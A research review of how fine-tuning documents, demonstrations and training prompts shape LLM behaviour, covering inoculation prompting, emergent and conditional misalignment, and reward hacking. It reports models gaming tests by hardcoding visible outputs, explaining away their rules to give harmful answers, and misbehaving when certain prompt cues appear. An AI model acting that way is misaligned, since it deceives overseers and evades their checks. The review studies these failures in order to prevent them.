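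The shop's position is different if most of its transcripts clearly show the agent keeping to the refund limit and only 2% are mistakes. The researchers came closer to this case when they reconstructed the agentic misalignment experiment by Li and colleagues. They reversed some of the demonstrations of good conduct, while the rest still supported the specification. Qwen2.5-32B, trained on both documents and demonstrations, misbehaved 6% of the time when none of the demonstrations were reversed, 31% when 2% were, and 67% when 20% were, which matches the rate before any of this training. So even a small share of bad examples can considerably increase misbehavior.

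The documents provided some protection. Without them, Qwen2.5's misconduct rate was already 65% when 2% of the demonstrations were reversed. Qwen3-32B was more resistant, and returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% were reversed.

Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5, which made the documents look more robust. But that curve started at about 50% misconduct with no reversed demonstrations, so close to the model's original rate that it had little room to get worse. Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues reported 5% for the same condition. When the researchers retested their released model, it misbehaved about 3% of the time, which supports the lower starting point. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers had to write their own reversed demonstrations.

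### Raising the price

In the main tests, the extra cost of the charter's crew varied from case to case. The researchers also fixed it at a series of levels to see whether the models would give up the charter when following it became too expensive. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, GLM-4.5-Air with charter documents chose the charter's crew about as often when the extra cost was high as when it was low. After the 164 profit examples, it chose that crew much less often as the extra cost rose.

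The contaminated model seems to follow the charter when doing so costs little and drop it when it costs a lot. It may be weighing the principle against the money, but a model that cares only about profit could produce a similar curve if it is bad at arithmetic. The bids have several parts, and the model has to name a crew without writing out its calculations, so it will make more mistakes when two totals are close. Some of those mistakes will happen to match the charter. While designing the task, the researchers had to widen the price differences before the profit-maximising choice stood out consistently. A better test would let the models calculate each total first, or print the totals in the prompt.

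The model also only reads the prices and never loses coins by choosing an expensive crew. The result therefore doesn't show how a trained-in principle would fare over a long run of actual losses, like those in the human experiments on rule-based insensitivity.

### Clauses that no example demonstrated

A developer can't demonstrate every rule in every situation, so one purpose of training on documents is to cover what the demonstrations leave out. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter. The documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but two of them, the limit of three voyages a week and the tie-breaker based on deferrals, never affected the choice in the examples.

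Models with and without charter documents learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but a shop could hardly rely on a rule that its model breaks about half the time.

Much of the benefit came from worked cases. About half of the documents applied the charter to a particular case, with named crews and figures, while the rest only described the practice. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with more description, the benefit shrank in both models. In a related test, they removed the worked cases for all seven clauses and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on ambiguous examples. The model followed the charter 65% of the time with the usual documents, 37% with descriptions alone and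 22% with no charter documents. On these figures, about two thirds of the documents' effect depended on the worked cases.

The researchers found a similar weakness in a second setting. They invented a "Python 4" programming language in which, for instance, every line ends with two semicolons and large numbers need underscores between groups of digits. Documents described eight rules, but the fine-tuning examples used only four of them. In GLM-4.5-Air, about 1,000 examples raised the use of those four rules from 76% to 91%, but use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. Perhaps the model learned that Python 4 programs don't use the other four because the examples never did.

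These results don't directly contradict the finding that reasons help. The instructions for generating the charter documents stated that a clerk's objective is to apply the charter exactly, but gave no reason why a crew with more deferrals should come first. This makes the documents closer to a detailed rulebook than to a specification that explains its values. The fictional world makes the test cleaner but also harder, because a model's original training includes many arguments for honesty and none for the deferral tie-breaker. General instruction training was also brief, at about a tenth of what the open model OLMo 3 received in its full pipeline, and most results come from a single training run.

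### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

All the dispatch experiments so far ended with imitation training. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The tasks were ambiguous, so choosing by the charter and choosing by price earned the same reward.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model with charter documents followed the charter more often than the control, by 20 or 34 percentage points depending on which of the paper's figures you use. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. Nothing in the reward favoured profit over the charter. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever method the model already uses most reliably, and comparing prices may be easier than applying seven clauses in order.

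When the model could reason in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes with phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some clauses or was disregarding them.

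OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning weakened the influence of documents. Stories about badly behaved AI affected a model's multiple-choice answers, but this effect tended to fade as the model learned to reason about mathematics and code. Most of the model's scores for good conduct in conversation improved during that training, whichever stories it had been given. The training tasks were unrelated to the conduct in the stories, so a trained-in tendency can weaken without any reward for the opposite behaviour.

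### Reciting a rule and following it

The researchers compared two copies of GLM-4.5-Air with charter documents, one fine-tuned on ambiguous examples and the other on the same kind of examples with the 164 profit examples mixed in. In their assignments, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second 13%, but the two were nearly identical in conversation.

Both models did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the seven clauses. When asked how they would pick a crew, they listed similar numbers of the charter's criteria. They also gave similar answers to general questions about whether to follow a rule or save money, such as whether to give an order to the supplier who is next in line under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. A developer who only talked to the two models would have no reason to prefer either.

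A person can also state a rule that no longer governs what they do. Skinner's apprentice might still recite the verse about the bellows perfectly years after he started going by the look of the fire, because he learned the verse from other people and the strokes from working with the coals. A similar separation could explain the clerk's behavior, since the 164 examples changed how the model fills in a line of a ledger but didn't concern how it should talk about the charter. In the company-policy experiment by Liu and colleagues, the mismatch was reversed, as more transcripts improved the model's conduct but made its answers about the policy worse.

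The comparison is limited because people often notice when they break a rule they profess, and may feel some pressure to change the rule or their behavior. The clerk names a crew without any reasoning, so its answer never connects the choice to the charter. Reasoning would not guarantee a different choice, however, since the Gemma 4 model quoted the charter and still picked the cheapest crew.

The researchers added reminders at test time to the prompts of Gemma 3 27B models trained on charter documents. Telling the model to act as an AI dispatcher made no significant difference, and neither did telling it to follow the charter by name. Writing out the charter's rules did increase compliance. So the model had the information in its weights, but a mention of the charter wasn't enough to make it apply that information. This resembles the reversed facts that fine-tuned models could use only when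 the original statement was in the prompt. The test is also one of the few direct comparisons of a principle in the weights with the same principle in the prompt, and the prompt was more effective.

### The cheese preferences again

The same paper tried to reproduce a result from Li and colleagues, who trained models on documents that explained cheese preferences by either affordability or American values, then on identical conversations about cheese. The documents might have made the models favour cheap or American things regardless of the conversations, or they might have changed what the models learned from the conversations. Only the second effect would show that documents can settle the meaning of ambiguous examples.

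To separate the two, the researchers trained six models with and without the documents and with and without the cheese conversations, and measured how strongly each version expressed the value. If T is that score, the effect of the documents on what the conversations teach is

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose the score for pro-American answers is 0.20 without the documents or the conversations, 0.25 with the conversations alone and 0.40 with the documents alone. If the score with both is 0.45, the expression equals zero, because the documents add 0.20 whether or not the conversations follow. If the score with both is 0.60, the expression equals 0.15, and the model has learned more about American values from the conversations than it would have without the documents.

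| Model | Affordability (95% interval) | American values (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| Gemma | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Qwen | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Granite | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

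The researchers found strong evidence that documents shift values directly, but what they consider weak evidence that documents change what models learn from the conversations. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the American documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them.

That judgement seems a little harsh. Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, one of them only just, and none lies below it. If there were no effect, the expected number above zero would be about 0.3. The effect is probably real in some models, but it isn't dependable. Llama, the family Li and colleagues used for this experiment, showed it clearly for American values but not at all for affordability. The intervals also come from single training runs, so they leave out the variation that retraining would produce. In addition, the researchers had to reconstruct some of the original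 data and scoring.

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) report a more favourable result with a larger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They adapted the method and report that fine-tuning on chats instilled the intended traits robustly, including in out-of-distribution situations. This fits the dispatch results, in which demonstrations mattered more than documents.

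### Rewarding what the principle forbids

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a model specifically for breaking its trained-in rules, which the dispatch experiments never did. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. This training combined documents, context distillation, and reinforcement learning in which another model graded how well the answers followed the constitution. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was written as a mathematics problem.

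In the original gpt-oss-20b, the rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they had caught up with the original model. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the change, but they still reached 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

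The constitution had a larger effect on how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on it argued that their rules didn't apply. One reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". After training with the same rewards, the original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. So the models trained on the constitution still used their rules, but interpreted them narrowly enough to permit what the training rewarded.

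Harmful answers stayed well above their earlier level even with the constitution in the prompt. Writing out the charter had helped the dispatch models, but their training had not rewarded them for getting around a rule. A stated rule may have little effect on a model that has learned to explain such rules away.

Some of the trained-in character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, for example by getting code to pass a test without solving the problem. The models with a constitution learned to cheat on new programming tasks too. But on short written tasks with an obvious way to game the score, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses words like "grateful", they cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. The constitution's preference for certain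 cheeses mostly survived both kinds of reward, while a preference for American companies often faded.

Models whose constitution explained the rules were about as likely as models with bare rules to give harmful answers and to argue their way around the rule against harm. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasons make a model less likely to reinterpret its rules. However, the constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America needs the world to trust its AI. That gives a model little help in deciding whether a particular request is harmful, and a single secret answer might not seem to threaten anyone's trust. Li and colleagues gave reasons that dealt directly with the temptation in their tests, and they didn't reward their models for giving in to it, whereas Khursheed and colleagues deliberately did. Khursheed and colleagues also tested only one fairly small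 model and trained it once on each constitution. A better explanation of the rules, or a less direct reward for breaking them, might have produced a different result.

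## Instructions given during training and the behaviour that remains without them

An instruction in the prompt during training can change what the model learns. Context distillation has to hide the instruction from the student, because a model that can read a policy during training may hardly learn it. The same effect is useful when developers want to keep a model from learning something. In October 2025, two groups working independently published a method that uses this effect, called inoculation prompting. Developers ask for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and remove that instruction after training. The model then shows less of the behaviour than if it had been trained without the instruction.

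Suppose the clerks in the shop's transcripts keep to the refund limit but also invent excuses, such as saying the computer won't allow the payment. The shop could rewrite thousands of transcripts, or it could add "In this chat, the agent makes up excuses" to each training prompt and leave that sentence out when customers use the model.

Most of these experiments keep the training examples fixed and vary the accompanying prompt, so they show more about how prompts and weights interact than about how descriptions compare with examples.

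### Why asking for a behaviour can reduce it

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a model that learns to answer maths questions from examples written in Spanish and capital letters. Suppose the developers want it to write in capitals but not in Spanish.

1. They add "You always respond in Spanish." to every training prompt.
2. The model already follows instructions, so it now gives Spanish words a high probability.
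3. Training changes the weights to make the example answers more probable. Since the Spanish is already probable, most of the change goes towards the capitals.
4. The developers remove the instruction. Nothing in the prompt now calls for Spanish, and training has done little to make it the default, so the model answers in English capitals.

The third step follows from the loss. Supervised fine-tuning reduces −ln p for each token of the example answer, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The model computes p from a score for each possible token, and training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the original model's probability of starting its answer with the Spanish word is 0.001 without the instruction and 0.98 with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.999 without the instruction and 0.02 with it, about a fiftieth as strong. The instruction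 doesn't make capitals more probable, so the push towards them stays strong.

Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with about 2,000 training examples. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed only one of the two features, first with an ordinary test prompt and then with an added instruction to be concise.

| Instruction during training | English capitals | Spanish, no capitals | English capitals (concise) | Spanish, no capitals (concise) |
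|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with a neutral instruction learned both features, Spanish and capitals, together. Asking for capitals during training separated them almost perfectly, although no training example contained Spanish without capitals. Asking for Spanish separated them less well, and 61% of that model's answers with the ordinary test prompt showed either both features or neither.

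Another of their experiments supports the explanation. They first taught Qwen to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish with the Bob prompt. When they used a neutral prompt in the second stage instead, the German spread to Bob. It also spread in a copy that had skipped the first stage and so had not learned to connect Alice with German. To prevent the spread, the prompt has to make the behaviour more probable, and a name can do this without an explicit command. In a similar test with capitals, however, the Alice prompt worked less well than a direct instruction.

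### Code that passes only the visible test

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a more practical problem. They trained a base version of Qwen 2 on cheating solutions to programming problems, which returned the exact value the visible test checked for. For some copies of the model, the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test.

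The model learned to cheat when it was trained without an instruction, but when it was told to cheat during training, it cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. Two of the four instructions tested left it better at the problems than it was before training. All four worked better than training without an instruction and then giving the model a rule against cheating at test time, which told it to write a general solution. Irrelevant training instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse.

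Wichers and colleagues propose a formula for how much of a behaviour remains. In words,

change without the instruction = k × (level that training rewards − level the original model shows with the instruction),

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose training rewards cheating every time and k is 0.9. If the instruction alone makes the original model cheat 70% of the time, training raises cheating without the instruction by 27 percentage points. If the instruction produces only 10% cheating, the rise is 81 points. Developers can therefore compare instructions before paying for any training. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour in the original model also tended to work better in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

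The fifth case was the base version of Qwen 2. None of the instructions made the original model cheat, so the formula predicts that they should not have helped, but they did. This model had little ability to follow instructions beforehand, so the instructions may have worked through a different mechanism, in which the model still learned to cheat during training but associated cheating with the instruction.

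The method can also remove traits the developers want. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, asking for playful answers during training stopped the model from learning not only playfulness but also empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be more empathetic. Small changes of wording can matter. When the aim was to reduce agreement with users' mistakes, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Anthropic also notes that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the effect.

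### Emergent misalignment

Inoculation prompting has attracted most interest as a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, which Betley and others reported in 2025. After being fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user, models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

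When the user in the training data asked for the insecure code for a class, training on the same code did not have this effect on standard tests. Tan and colleagues think the request works as an inoculation, because it explains the bad code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

Researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to three sets of training data. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that exploit a flawed scoring rule, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on each set without the instruction made models broadly misaligned. Including the instruction in training greatly reduced this misalignment when the models were tested without it. Models trained on the insecure code still wrote insecure code, presumably because the instruction described malice in general and not the coding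 habit. "You are evil." worked much less well than wording that included "malicious".

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an instruction affects which answers it tries as well as what it learns from them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested the method in Anthropic's production training, where a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. But permission to cheat can lead a model to try cheating more often. Azarbal and colleagues address this by collecting answers under prompts that discourage misconduct, then training on them as if the prompts had permitted it.

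Few outsiders can examine a company's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) have released the code, data and models from their UK AI Security Institute study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. This should make independent tests easier.

### Conditional misalignment

Testing a model without the training instruction can't show whether the behaviour is gone or would return with a similar prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that it often returns. They call this conditional misalignment, in which the model behaves well on standard questions but badly when the prompt contains cues from its training.

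Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the tests also used. The trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten copies with inoculation, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested with no system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. One copy still adopted the persona, and the researchers left it out of the later tests.

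Restoring the instruction brought the rate to nearly 100%, which is not very surprising because the instruction asks for an unexpected character. But "When roleplaying, be funny!" also raised the rate to 90% in some copies, though it did not raise it in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" raised the rate. A model trained this way may therefore respond more to the words a prompt shares with the training instruction than to the prompt's meaning.

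The effect on general misconduct was weaker. Models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation and 6% with it, but the inoculated models did so 13% of the time when given the instruction again. A different instruction, to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might, suppressed the persona in every copy, and only very similar prompts brought it back. How readily the trained behaviour returns therefore depends heavily on the instruction's wording.

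Harmless prompts also brought back misconduct in models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. One of these prompts, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code." could bring back some misconduct. For the shop, a system prompt forbidding made-up excuses might lead to them if it resembles the sentence used in training.

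Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by changing its general behaviour or by learning to behave differently when certain cues appear. Inoculation reduces the first kind of change, but it also puts the same cue in every bad example. The formula that Wichers and colleagues propose doesn't cover this problem, because it compares only prompts with and without the training instruction and leaves out prompts that merely resemble it.

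### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

In Anthropic's production training, unlike in most of these experiments, the model learns from its own answers and reasons in writing before giving them. These two differences might make inoculation safer. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both features in supervised fine-tuning. They trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do this but to answer everything else truthfully and helpfully. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to other questions with that instruction in the prompt.

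| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the researchers kept | 3.1% |

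Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved its rate of misconduct and eliminated misconduct under harmless or opposite prompts. In a further test with a longer instruction, the same method helped DeepSeek but not Qwen.

The reasoning may help because it gives a harmless motive for each wrong answer, such as the user wanting one. But the figure had already fallen from 18.4% to 6.3% without any reasoning in the training data. The fairer comparison is therefore between 6.3% and 3.1%, which still favours reasoning but by much less. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they can only suggest why the method seems to work better in Anthropic's training.

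### Narrowing the cue

If every training prompt contains the instruction, the model never sees an example of good behaviour without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) supply such examples by setting aside a small share of the data, usually 5%, in which the unwanted behaviour doesn't appear. They repeat these clean examples to fill a quarter of training and give them varied prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted behaviour. The remaining examples get the usual instruction.

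In all six settings, models trained this way showed less of the unwanted behaviour under prompts that didn't ask for it than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average they also kept more of the behaviour the researchers wanted. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less, so the contrast between prompts matters. The models trained with that contrast still showed more of the unwanted behaviour across these prompts than models trained only on clean data.

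The method depends on identifying clean examples correctly. Mislabelling bad examples as clean considerably increased the unwanted behaviour, while mislabelling clean examples as bad did little harm. The shop should therefore set aside only transcripts in which it is sure the clerk was honest.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on the unwanted behaviour alone. They attach this adapter to the model and keep it fixed while they train a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training pushes the second less towards learning it.

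This method removes the instruction that later prompts might resemble, and its simplest version produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. It also works for behaviour that no instruction can produce. In one test, a model trained only on enciphered French learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. An instruction couldn't have prevented the model from learning the cipher, because the original model didn't know how to use it.

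The simplest version of the adapter strongly suppressed unwanted behaviour but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and a version that kept more produced more triggers. Results also varied widely between settings. The adapter learns the behaviour from examples while the prompt describes it, so the comparison isn't purely between a prompt and weights. But it shows that inoculation can work without a written instruction, as long as something else makes the unwanted behaviour probable during training.

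### A rule about mistakes and a description of honesty

Instructions can also weaken the spread of good behaviour. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which an assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. They then tested the model on much longer tasks in which its system prompt gave it a secret objective, such as booking expensive flights on one airline, and told it not to reveal it.

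When questioned afterwards, the original model revealed nothing about its objective, while the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. A trained-in disposition to admit errors had partly overridden a stated rule to keep a secret. Some of this may reflect a general decline in following system prompts, because training also lowered the model's compliance from 72% to 61% when those prompts conflicted with users' requests.

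The researchers then repeated the training with one of three instructions in every prompt, and removed it for the tests.

| Instruction during training | Effect on what the model later revealed |
|---|---|
| Admit mistakes in factual answers when the user asks | Fell to nothing in two of four tasks |
| Be an assistant who values honesty above all else | Rose in two of four tasks |
| Never admit that an answer was wrong | Rose in one of four tasks |

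The first result is what the account of inoculation predicts. An instruction to admit factual mistakes fully explains the training examples, so training puts little pressure on the model to become more honest elsewhere. The second result is harder to explain, because a description of an honest character also makes admissions more probable. The description may fit the examples less well, since half of them begin with a false answer that an honest assistant wouldn't give, and this would leave more for training to change. But poor fit can't be the whole explanation, because an instruction never to admit errors fits the examples worst of all and had only a small effect.

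Another possibility is that the description gives the admissions a broader meaning. With the narrow rule in the prompt, a model can treat each admission as following a rule about factual questions, whereas the description lets it treat the admission as an instance of honesty, which also applies to secret objectives. This would fit the results on Claude's constitution and the cheese preferences, in which the text accompanying the examples affected how far they generalized.

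Character descriptions do not always widen a disposition. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes a character, yet it made malice spread less. The two honesty prompts differ in scope and length as well as form, so comparing them does not establish that rules narrow a disposition and descriptions widen it. Only the description mentions telling the truth when it conflicts with other objectives, which is close to what the tests measured. A better experiment would add a broad rule, such as "Always tell the truth about anything you have done", and a narrow character, such as an assistant who is proud of correcting its factual slips. If the broad rule worked as well as the broad character, scope would be the better explanation.

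### Behaviour that depends on a cue

The cue for a trained-in behaviour doesn't have to be an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, with no inoculation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to write them as Python text. Some later training on good conversations can also hide misalignment on standard questions while the coding cue still brings it out, though after 10,000 such conversations the rate with the cue was only 0.4%.

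Developers can also choose the cue deliberately. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show an unwanted behaviour only when the prompt contained both the usual instruction and a password. The models showed the behaviour much less when the prompt contained only one of the two, or when the password was wrong. A company could strip the password from users' messages before they reach the model.

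In cases like these, the behaviour depends on both the prompt and training, so it makes little sense to ask which one it comes from. Training has changed w, but the change affects p(y | x, c; w) mainly for certain values of c, so the disposition hardly appears without the cue. The cue would in turn have little or no effect on a model that hadn't had this training. The stated rule and the trained-in disposition are then parts of one mechanism, and a developer can't test either of them alone. The shop would have to check for invented excuses with the system prompt that its customers' chats will use, and check again whenever it rewrites that prompt.
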